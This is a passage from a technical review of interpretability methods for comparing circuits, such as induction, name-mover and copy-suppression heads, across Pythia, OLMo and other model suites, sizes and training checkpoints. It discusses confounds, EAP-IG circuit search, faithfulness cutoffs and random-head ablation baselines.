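| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M (five sizes) | 300B each | Steps 0 and 1 | 10, with the original | Public, exact order known |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4.05T (7B), 5.6T (13B), 6.6T (32B) | Step 0 (1B), step 150 (7B) | 1, plus a partial rerun of 1B | Public |
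| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 1.41 million steps in the main stage (7B) | Steps 0 and 1,000 (7B) | 1 | Public |
| LLM360 Amber | 7B | About 1.3T | Numbered by index | 1 | Public |
| Qwen3 (dense) | 0.6B to 32B (six sizes) | 36T each | None | 1 | Closed |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B (five sizes) | 2T to 14T | None | 1 | Closed |

### What changes along with size in Pythia

Even in Pythia, other things vary along with size. The next table gives each model's number of layers, its width (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token), its attention heads per layer, the size of each head (width divided by heads) and its peak learning rate. The last column divides 299.9 billion tokens by the number of parameters.

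| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head size | Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 10 | 21,300 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 10 | 9,800 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3 | 740 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2 | 210 |
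| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 | 25 |

The learning rate matters most for claims about timing. He and colleagues trained three 31M-parameter models on the same 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, from the same starting weights. The runs differed only in the learning rate of the last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into logits. A higher rate made that matrix develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss (the model's average prediction error), so the learning rate can change when part of a model develops even if the model's size stays the same. They varied the rate for only one matrix and ran each setting once, so the experiment does not show how much Pythia's eightfold range of learning rates affects when, say, induction heads form.

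Depth and width mostly increase together, and only some pairs of models differ in just one of them. The 1.4B model has the same number of layers as the 410M model and the same width as the 1B model. Among adjacent sizes, 6.9B and 12B give the cleanest comparison because they share a learning rate and a head size, but the 12B model is less than twice as large as the 6.9B.

Pythia-1B has fewer layers than the 410M model and far larger attention heads than any other model in the suite. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) excluded it from every comparison across sizes, partly because of this shape and partly because of its number format. EleutherAI trained the other models in fp16 but switched the 1B model to bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision, after its loss spiked late in an fp16 run. Nobody has measured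 whether the difference in format affects the model's mechanisms.

The second reason is that the 1B checkpoint labelled step 116,000 appears to come from a different training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, but those at step 116,000 differ from both. A researcher who plotted a head's score at every checkpoint might see a sudden jump at step 116,000 and mistake it for a change in the model.

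BLOOM, a multilingual suite, has errors like Pythia's. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 intermediate BLOOM checkpoints formed five pairs of exact copies, and discarded both checkpoints in each pair because nothing showed which label was right. Comparing files for exact duplicates and measuring how far the weights move between neighbouring checkpoints take little compute and together catch both kinds of fault.

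### Larger also means less trained for its size

Every Pythia model is trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. Pythia-70M gets about 4,300 (300 billion ÷ 70 million), and Pythia-12B gets 25 (300 billion ÷ 12 billion). In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. The 12B model is close to that ratio, and the 70M model exceeds it by a factor of about 200.

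A trend across final Pythia checkpoints therefore has at least two possible explanations. If a circuit is less tidy in the 12B model, the cause could be the model's size, or the circuit might have become tidier with more training.

A researcher can use the suite's own checkpoints to test whether differences in training tokens per parameter explain the trend. To give the smaller models 25 tokens per parameter as well, they can take the 1.4B model at about step 17,000, the 410M model at about step 5,000 and the 70M model at about step 840 (the nearest checkpoint is step 1,000). If the trend remains, those differences cannot be the whole explanation. The test is imperfect because the learning rate falls steadily over a run, and these checkpoints come before most of that fall.

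Researchers also have to choose how to count parameters. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. Embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only a small part of those in Pythia-12B. Without them, the 70M model has 18.9 million parameters and about 15,900 training tokens per parameter. The largest of the eight original models is then about 600 times the size of the smallest, instead of about 170 times.

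In Qwen3, as in Pythia, the number of training tokens per parameter falls as model size grows, but the ratios are much higher, from about 60,000 at 0.6B to 2,600 at 14B. The larger OLMo 2 models were trained on more text, so the ratio falls only from about 580 at 7B to 210 at 32B.

### Matching by tokens, compute or loss

Comparing two models fairly during training requires deciding what counts as the same point. Pythia models at the same step have seen the same number of tokens, but Wang, Tang and Qi caution that this does not imply equal loss, compute or progress through learning.

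Matching checkpoints by tokens shows what difference size makes when two models have trained on the same text. Pythia is unusually good for this because its models saw the same text in the same order. Matching by tokens is a natural choice for testing a claim such as "this head appears after about 2 billion tokens".

Matching by compute compares models that have used the same amount of training computation. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that formula, Pythia-410M has used as much compute at the end of training as Pythia-1.4B has at about step 41,000. But the 410M model has finished its learning-rate schedule at a tenth of the peak, while the 1.4B model is still above 80% of its own peak, so the comparison is between a finished model and an unfinished one. Over the full range of the suite, the comparison is no longer meaningful,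 because Pythia-12B matches the finished 70M model at around step 840, before the 12B model's learning rate has completed its initial rise. A proper compute-matched test needs separate models, each trained to completion on its own budget.

Researchers can match checkpoints by loss to test whether two models that predict text equally well do so in the same way. They measure both models' loss on the same held-out text and pick checkpoints where it is equal. If a difference between the models' circuits disappears at equal loss, size may have mattered only by helping the larger model improve faster. If the difference remains, overall predictive skill does not explain it.

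Some checkpoints have no counterpart with the same training loss at another model size. Wang, Tang and Qi report that the 160M model's smoothed training loss reached its lowest point, 2.465, at around step 76,000. The 410M model ended at about 2.17, so only an earlier checkpoint of the 410M model can match the 160M model's loss.

The small models also get worse late in training. The 70M model's loss was lowest at around step 50,000, about a third of the way through. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M. A mechanism missing from a small model's final checkpoint may have been present earlier, so it is worth checking an earlier checkpoint before concluding that small models lack it. The effect may extend beyond very small models. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports that models below 7 billion parameters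 have difficulty late in training discarding information they don't need for prediction.

Loss per token is not a fair way to match models from different families, because their tokenizers split text differently. OLMo 2's vocabulary, for example, is about twice the size of Pythia's. Matching on loss per byte, or on accuracy on the task under study, avoids the problem. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models from four families acquire skills in a similar order if a skill counts as acquired at a fixed accuracy, but not if it counts as acquired at a fraction of each model's best score.

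### When Pythia is too weak or too old

Small Pythia models fail the competence check on many tasks. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the 70M model scored 30–67%, while the four larger models all reached at least 92.9%. Liu and colleagues excluded models below 410M because they performed poorly. Biderman and colleagues found that models below 1 billion parameters did badly on arithmetic and trivia questions, even late in training and with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. For such tasks, at most five or six Pythia sizes are usable. The smallest of these is 410M or 1B, and PolyPythias stops at 410M, so there is little chance to test other seeds.

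The Pythia models are also limited by their age. Pythia-12B was trained on about a hundredth as many tokens per parameter as Qwen3-14B, and none of the Pythia models have had post-training, so they can't be used to study how an assistant refuses a request or works through a long chain of reasoning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used OLMo 2 7B as its main model because it was the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, and used two Pythia models to check that the results were not specific to OLMo 2 7B.

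Pythia from 160M upward is still the best choice for a claim about size on a simple language task, with the 1B model reported separately. Claims about seeds need PolyPythias, whose six special 160M models can show whether the starting weights or the data order is responsible. Pythia and the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints are a good pair for finding when a mechanism forms within the first few billion tokens, because each training step covers the same number of tokens in both. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 are better for a mechanism that might change over trillions of tokens.

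Testing a claim about what post-training does to a mechanism requires models from before and after post-training. Qwen3 has such pairs at five sizes. OLMo 2 has fewer sizes but also provides models from the stages in between. Gemma 3 is the easiest suite for testing claims about sparse autoencoder features in capable models at several sizes, but it can't be used to determine when the features formed.

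## Repeating a circuit analysis at each model size

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of how circuits compare across model sizes. The team measured four simple behaviours in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the six sizes up to 2.8 billion, they also looked for the circuit behind each behaviour at all 154 checkpoints, nearly 3,700 searches in total.

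Later researchers have added controls, mostly while comparing models from different families. Put together, the procedure is:

1. Confirm that each model can do the task.
2. Give every model the same prompts, after checking how each tokenizer splits them.
3. Search for the circuit afresh in each model.
4. Identify heads by functional tests instead of by layer and head number.
5. Ablate those heads, then ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers for comparison.
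6. Express the effects as a share of each model's own baseline performance.
7. Report the heads' positions as relative depth.

Tigges and colleagues did not compare their heads with random ones, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

### Tasks, competence and tokenizers

The four tasks came from earlier interpretability research. Each clean prompt has a nearly identical corrupted version with a different correct answer.

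| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt | Score | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit of the right name minus the wrong one | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | A female name replaces "Paul" | Logit of the expected pronoun minus the other | 70 |
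| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 1732 becomes 1701 | Probability of years after 32 minus the rest | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "keys" becomes "key" | Probability of agreeing verbs minus the rest | 200 |

By the end of training, all the models except Pythia-70M tended to reach the same performance. Pythia-70M never learned the indirect object task, so Tigges and colleagues left that model out of their analysis of how models do the task.

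The result of the competence check can depend heavily on the prompts and the scoring. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 small nearly always preferred the right name in Wang and colleagues' sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy on the task at 79.7%. But Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, concluded that GPT-2 small can't do the task at all, because the right name was its top prediction on only 13% of prompts and beat the wrong name on only 57%. Xu chose names that are single tokens for three other models, so GPT-2's tokenizer may have split some of them. Before dropping a model for failing, it is worth trying prompts it is known to handle.

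All Pythia models share a tokenizer, so Tigges and colleagues could give every size identical input. Comparisons between families are harder because their tokenizers can differ. If one tokenizer splits "Katherine" in two, every later token shifts by one position, and the logit for the name is only the logit for its first piece. Xu compared Pythia-1B with OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, using only words that are single tokens in all three. This excluded years in the 1900s from the greater-than task.

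*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) instead filtered names separately for each model, which keeps more sentences but can mean that models are tested on different sentences. For factual questions, it ran one test on those each model could answer correctly and another on those every model in the family could answer correctly. With only the first test, a difference between sizes could arise because the larger model was tested on harder questions.

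### Scoring every connection

The most direct way to find a circuit is to corrupt one connection, or "edge", at a time and measure how much performance changes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and larger models have far more. Tigges and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation that Hanna and colleagues introduced, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

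EAP-IG builds on plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used to find circuits. EAP works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, recording every component's output both times.
2. Turn the task score into a loss by reversing its sign.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at each component's input on the clean prompt. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that input changed slightly.
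4. For each connection, multiply the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the connection were corrupted.

This scores every connection using two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. However, a gradient describes only small changes. If the loss is flat around the clean prompt, the gradient is zero and so is the score, even if fully corrupting the connection would ruin the answer. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

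score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input to v), for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sending component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, x and x′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, L is the loss and v is the receiving component. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. Suppose the outputs are single numbers that differ by 2, and the five gradients are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the last at the clean prompt. EAP uses only the clean-prompt gradient and scores the connection at 2 × 0 = 0, while EAP-IG uses the mean of all five and scores it at 2 × 0.24 = 0.48.

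### Choosing a circuit at 80% faithfulness

Tigges and colleagues built each circuit from the connections with the largest absolute scores, so a circuit could include components that work against the right answer. To test a circuit, they ran the model on clean prompts but gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. They used binary search, starting between one connection and 5% of the total, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. For example, if the model's logit difference was 4, the circuit's had to be at least 3.2.

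Researchers calculate this percentage in different ways. Hanna and colleagues count performance on corrupted prompts as 0%, so faithfulness is (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If the corrupted prompts in this example give a logit difference of −4, a circuit that reaches 3.2 has recovered 7.2 of the 8 points, or 90%. A comparison across model sizes has to use the same formula for every model.

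The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness cutoff. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore reports how many connections a circuit needs to reach each of several faithfulness levels, all at least 85%. EAP-IG circuits may not reach the cutoff at all. When Hanna and colleagues used logit difference to find the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits found by corrupting each connection individually quickly passed 0.8.

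Researchers also need to use the same search method at every size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with another attribution method, RelP, and found that their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A researcher who switched methods between a small model and a large one could easily mistake the effect of the method for an effect of size.

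There are ways to make the search more reliable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a circuit-finding competition included some that combined several methods and some that filtered out components with unstable effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. They also warn against a lenient faithfulness test that keeps all outgoing connections of any component in the circuit. In their experiments, the lenient test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

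### Identifying heads by function

Having found the circuits, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in them with tests from earlier papers:

| Type of head | What it does | Functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Copies a name to the output | How often the name is among the five tokens the head promotes most |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logits of words that appeared earlier and are already strongly predicted | How much of the head's effect remains when everything except this suppression is ablated |
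| Successor | Promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | How often the next item gets a bigger boost than any other item in the test set |
| Duplicate-token | Attends to an earlier copy of the same token | Average attention to the earlier copy in a repeated string |
| Induction | Continues a repeated pattern | Average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy |

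To count as a Name Mover or copy suppression head, a head had to score above 10% on the test for that type. Tigges and colleagues used a causal test for S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the Name Movers away from the repeated name. A head qualified only if ablating the positional information it sends lowered the logit difference, reduced the Name Movers' attention to the right name and increased their attention to the wrong one.

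The tests showed that copy suppression heads help Pythia predict the right name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower that name's logit. By the time these heads act, Pythia already strongly predicts both names, and the heads lower the logit of the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.

Attention patterns alone can be misleading. Xu gave Pythia-1B prompts that state where two people live and then ask about one of them. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the correct city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly "attention sinks", heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

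### Testing how the heads work together

For the indirect object task, Tigges and colleagues also used path patching to check whether the heads pass information to one another as they do in GPT-2 small. They worked backwards from the output and calculated a score for each of three steps:

- **Output:** the Name Movers' and copy suppression heads' share of all heads' direct effects on the logit difference.
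- **Name selection:** the S-Inhibition Heads' share of all heads' effects on the Name Movers.
- **Repetition signal:** the induction and duplicate-token heads' share of all heads' effects on the S-Inhibition Heads.

The calculation uses the absolute value of each effect. If the absolute direct effects of the Name Movers and copy suppression heads total 4, and those of all heads total 5, the output score is 80%.

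In models from 160M to 2.8B, the output score was above 70% and the other scores were generally above 50%. Tigges and colleagues tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They found no dramatic shift in any score.

Pythia-160M's circuit is the one exception to the similarity across sizes, because it has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. Induction heads can supply the same signal, so this difference is consistent with the claim that the models share a general algorithm, but it contradicts the stronger claim that they use the same types of head.

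The repetition score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a head counted towards it if its induction or duplicate-token score was merely above the model's average. Many unrelated heads might meet that threshold, and without a random control it is unclear how far above chance a score of 50% is.

### Random controls and baselines

Removing any set of heads can damage a model, so the effect of ablating a circuit means little until we know what ablating other heads would do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a random set with the same number of each type of component, and calculates:

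necessity = (accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

Xu also matched the heads' layers. The table below shows changes in accuracy on the indirect object task, in percentage points, with averages for ten random sets of heads from the same layers in brackets.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Previous-token heads | Name Mover candidates | S-Inhibition candidates |
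|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

These results show why the baseline matters. Ablating the S-Inhibition candidates in Pythia-1B lowers accuracy by 33 points, while ablating the Name Mover candidates in OLMoE lowers it by only 18. But OLMoE's baseline accuracy was much lower, so the necessity formula gives almost the same effect for both models, 32% for Pythia-1B and 30% for OLMoE.

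One random set isn't enough to estimate chance. In Xu's S-Inhibition test in OLMo, the first random set happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, which made the candidates' effect look infinitely larger than chance. Over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, and the candidates' effect was about five times that average.

Matching control heads by layer works poorly for the first layer, where almost any head may be essential. In OLMo, the five heads that Xu selected for continuing a series were all in that layer. Ablating them cut accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from the same layer cut it by 58 on average. Small models may also have too few heads to choose from. Pythia-1B has eight per layer, so if five belong to the circuit, only three are left for the control.

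Accuracy may not reveal an ablation's effect. Ablating the S-Inhibition candidates in OLMoE hardly changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still ranked the correct name first, but by a much smaller margin. Xu recommends reporting both accuracy and logit difference.

A simple way to compute relative depth is to number the layers from 0 and divide each layer's number by the last layer's. Layer 4 of Pythia-160M is then at 4/11, or 0.36, and the closest match in the 24-layer Pythia-410M is layer 8, at 0.35. Relative depth is less precise in smaller models, since adjacent layers are 0.2 apart in Pythia-70M and 0.03 apart in Pythia-2.8B.

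### When abilities and heads appear

Tigges and colleagues found that models of very different sizes learned the tasks after reading similar amounts of text. The relevant heads appeared at about the same time as the abilities:

- Most models' induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and greater-than ability followed immediately.
- Successor heads, which also support the greater-than task, emerged in a similar period.
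- Name Movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the indirect object task.
- Copy suppression heads emerged in the same period, but at more varied speeds.

This is a narrow window in a run of 300 billion tokens, especially for models whose sizes differ by a factor of 40. But it contains only three Pythia checkpoints, at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, which are too few to tell whether, for example, Pythia-2.8B formed its Name Movers slightly before Pythia-410M did.

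Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the speed of Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that learning may have a speed limit because the necessary heads take a certain amount of training to form. This could explain why extra size stops helping, but not why the largest models were slower.

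The two largest models also had the lowest peak learning rate in the suite, which might have slowed them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M was equally slow with a rate five times as high. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required, so it is unknown whether Name Movers formed late in those models.

### Heads that change jobs

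Within Pythia-160M, the heads doing a job could change while performance held steady. Head (4,6), meaning head 6 in layer 4, became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head (5,9), at a relative depth of 0.45, was the model's main successor head until late in training. As it lost this role, head (11,0) in the final layer became a stronger successor head.

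A list of the circuit's heads made at 20 billion tokens would therefore have been wrong about (4,6) soon afterwards, while a description of the algorithm would have remained accurate. Tigges and colleagues think performance may have stayed steady because the model can compensate for lost components, but they did not test this.

They also measured how much each checkpoint's circuit overlapped with those at earlier checkpoints. Larger models generally had higher overlap and fewer abrupt changes, while the circuits in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M fluctuated the most. Even so, the gendered pronoun circuit could change considerably late in training.

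### Whether circuits grow with model size

Tigges and colleagues report that larger models have larger circuits. They averaged the number of components in each model's circuit over all its checkpoints and correlated that average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the indirect object task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They interpret this as several heads in a large model sharing a job that fewer heads do in a small one.

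But larger models also have more components. Pythia-70M has 54 attention heads and MLPs in total, and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056. Across the six sizes, this total correlates with the number of parameters at 0.90. If a circuit always took up the same share of the network, its size would therefore also correlate with the number of parameters at 0.90, matching the highest correlation that Tigges and colleagues found. Their correlations don't show that large models use a greater share of their components for a task. The indirect object result also includes Pythia-70M, which had the smallest circuit but can't do the task.

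The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted provide a better test. The table shows each circuit's share multiplied by the number of possible connections, which is determined by how many layers and heads the model has.

| Model | Heads and MLPs | Possible connections | Share in the circuit | Approximate number in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 54 | 1,300 | 30.9% | 400 |
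| Pythia-410M | 408 | 80,600 | 4.4% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,000 | 9.1% | 900 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 408 | 80,600 | 2.8% | 2,300 |

On this task, circuit size follows the number of available components more closely than the number of parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model's circuit has about a third fewer connections. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but far fewer components, and its circuit has about a quarter as many connections as Pythia-410M's.

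These results cover only one task. ACDC, the algorithm that found these circuits, doesn't hold faithfulness fixed, so the circuits may not be equally complete. A fairer test would use the same faithfulness level for every circuit and report both the number of components and their share of the network.

### Extending the study beyond Pythia

In the original study, Tigges and colleagues had to use tasks simple enough for small models. They expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show less consistency across sizes. They also studied only one model family and did not look for circuits in models above 2.8B parameters.

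Searching larger models for circuits is probably practical now, at least for single checkpoints. *CircuitKIT* (2026) applies EAP-IG with the same settings to models from six families, on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. Its searches score whole components instead of connections, and the slowest took 366 seconds, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The design also includes random circuits for comparison.

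Xu's results challenge the idea of a common algorithm more seriously. In the indirect object task, the most important heads were previous-token heads in Pythia-1B, S-Inhibition heads in OLMo and Name Mover heads in OLMoE. Ablating the Name Mover candidates in Pythia-1B slightly improved accuracy. This is especially surprising because Tigges and colleagues found that Name Mover and copy suppression heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the output across the Pythia models.

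Differences in method could explain part of this. Xu chose Name Mover candidates by where they attend, without checking that they copy the name, and ablated each head's whole output instead of a particular path. Other heads may also have compensated. These later heads clearly matter, because Pythia-1B's logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47 when Xu ablated the Name Mover and S-Inhibition candidates together.

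The importance of the previous-token heads is harder to explain. Induction heads depend on them, and Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads feed the rest of the circuit. But in Xu's experiment, ablating the induction heads lowered accuracy by only one point. Testing both sets of heads on the same prompts with both kinds of ablation would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

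Models could also use the same information but carry it in different heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found small sets of activation directions that control the answer to the indirect object task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Intervening on these directions reversed the answer in every model. With the effects of sentence template and task variables removed, the strongest correlation between two models' directions averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled.

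## Following a mechanism through training and across random seeds

Checkpoints show the order in which a model's parts formed, including parts that are missing from the finished model. This order can rule out a causal claim. If a model can already do a task at a checkpoint where the head supposedly responsible has not yet formed, something else must be producing the ability at that point. The opposite order proves less, since a head that forms before an ability may be unrelated to it. Researchers can also check whether a finding depends on when training stopped or on the random seed.

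### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

A language model's loss mostly falls smoothly, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported a small bump early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. During the bump, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their ability to learn from context, which the paper measured by comparing the loss on tokens late in a text with the loss on early ones.

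Many other things change early in training, so this timing alone is weak evidence that the heads caused the improvement. The paper therefore also describes a change to the architecture that affected whether and when induction heads could form. The improvement in learning from context shifted to match. However, the paper rates its evidence as stronger for small models than for large ones.

According to van der Wal and colleagues, that study is the source of the estimate that induction heads form after about 2.5 billion tokens, but this figure should not be treated as a constant. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found that, in a minimal task and a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would make the head take four times as long to appear. All Pythia models train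 on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which may explain some of the agreement in timing between Pythia sizes.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows how a finding can depend on when training stops. It studies a two-layer transformer trained on a task that requires copying a label from earlier in the input. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, the connection helped the model. A researcher analyzing one of those checkpoints would have correctly included the connection in the circuit, but that circuit would no longer have been accurate by the end of training.

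### Early and final circuits

Tigges and colleagues had already seen individual heads change function in Pythia-160M. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured how much of an induction circuit changes in this way, using the three models from the indirect object experiment: Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which the pair A B occurs once and A occurs again later. A head passed if, at the second A, its attention to B was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

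| Model | Heads in the final circuit | Tokens before about two-thirds of them passed | Share of training | Overlap between first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 6 billion | 2% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

The third and last columns seem to conflict. By one measure most of the circuit is there almost from the start, but by the other the early circuit has little in common with the final one.

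The last column gives the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads the two circuits share divided by the number of heads in either circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the same measure to connections. Suppose the early circuit consists of heads *a, b, c, d* and *e*, and the final circuit of *a, b* and *f*. The early circuit contains two of the three final heads, so recovery is 67%. The two circuits share two of six heads in total, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap is lower than recovery because its denominator also includes *c, d* and *e*, which are only in the early circuit. This example matches Xu's description of Pythia-1B, in which three early heads dropped out and one new head joined.

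In OLMo 1B, no early heads dropped out, so recovery equals overlap. An overlap of 0.33 must therefore come from a checkpoint where only one of the three final heads had passed, earlier than the checkpoint in the table, where two had. The same score reflects replacement in Pythia-1B and gradual growth in OLMo 1B, so anyone who reports a Jaccard overlap between checkpoints should also report how many heads left and how many joined.

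An overlap of 0.33 is still far above chance. Random sets of five and three heads from Pythia-1B's 128 would share about 0.12 heads on average. But these circuits are so small that a single head crossing the threshold changes the recovery figure by a quarter or a third. Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 times the baseline, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

Xu concludes that researchers don't need the final model to find most of a circuit. This holds if they want a shortlist of heads to examine, but they still need the final model to know which heads it uses, because the early list includes heads that later drop out and can miss heads that join very late. The full final set had passed by 80 billion tokens in Pythia-1B and 1.7 trillion in OLMoE, but in OLMo 1B only at the last checkpoint, after 3 trillion.

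### What happens to the heads that drop out

A head that stops passing an attention test might still contribute to the task. Xu therefore ablated the heads that no longer passed and compared the drop in performance with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

In Pythia-1B, ablating the three heads early in training lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, ablating them had no more effect than ablating random heads. By then, all three had become attention sinks, with their attention fixed on the first token.

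In OLMoE, ablating the heads that had dropped out still lowered the score by 4.0 points at the end of training. One of these heads had also become a sink and no longer mattered. The two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, and ablating one of them alone lowered the score by 3.1 points. Xu also ablated a head that had been a duplicate-token head throughout and never came close to passing the induction test. This lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

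So the attention test picks out heads at an early checkpoint that will soon be irrelevant, and at any checkpoint it can miss heads that the task depends on. The standard account of induction starts with a previous-token head, not a duplicate-token head, so OLMoE may have a second way to reach the same answer. Only one of the three models showed this, and Xu had only one seed of each.

The accuracy figures don't fit well with Xu's description of the ability as stable while the heads responsible for it change. At the end of training, the models predicted the right token on only about 4–5% of the sequences. Accuracy must have been at least 10% at the early checkpoints, since ablation removed 10 points, so Pythia-1B and OLMoE got worse at this test during training. The test used random tokens, and the models may have kept the ability on ordinary text, but Xu did not check this at each checkpoint.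 Some of the change in heads could accompany a real decline in how much the models rely on this kind of copying.

### How the spacing of checkpoints limits claims about speed

Xu also counted attention sinks at each checkpoint. In OLMo 1B they made up 7.4% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. In the other two models the share rose gradually.

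Xu took no measurements between 117 and 264 billion tokens, an interval of 70,000 training steps, so the data can't show whether the heads changed within a few hundred steps or steadily over the whole interval. Xu acknowledges this limitation in the paper but calls the jump sharp in the abstract.

The contrast with the other models also depends on whether the token scale is linear or logarithmic. The next table gives each model's main rise per token and per doubling of the token count.

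| Model | Interval (tokens) | Share of heads that are sinks | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 6 to 80 billion | 10.9% to 46.1% | 0.48 | 10 |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 billion | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 billion | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 16 |

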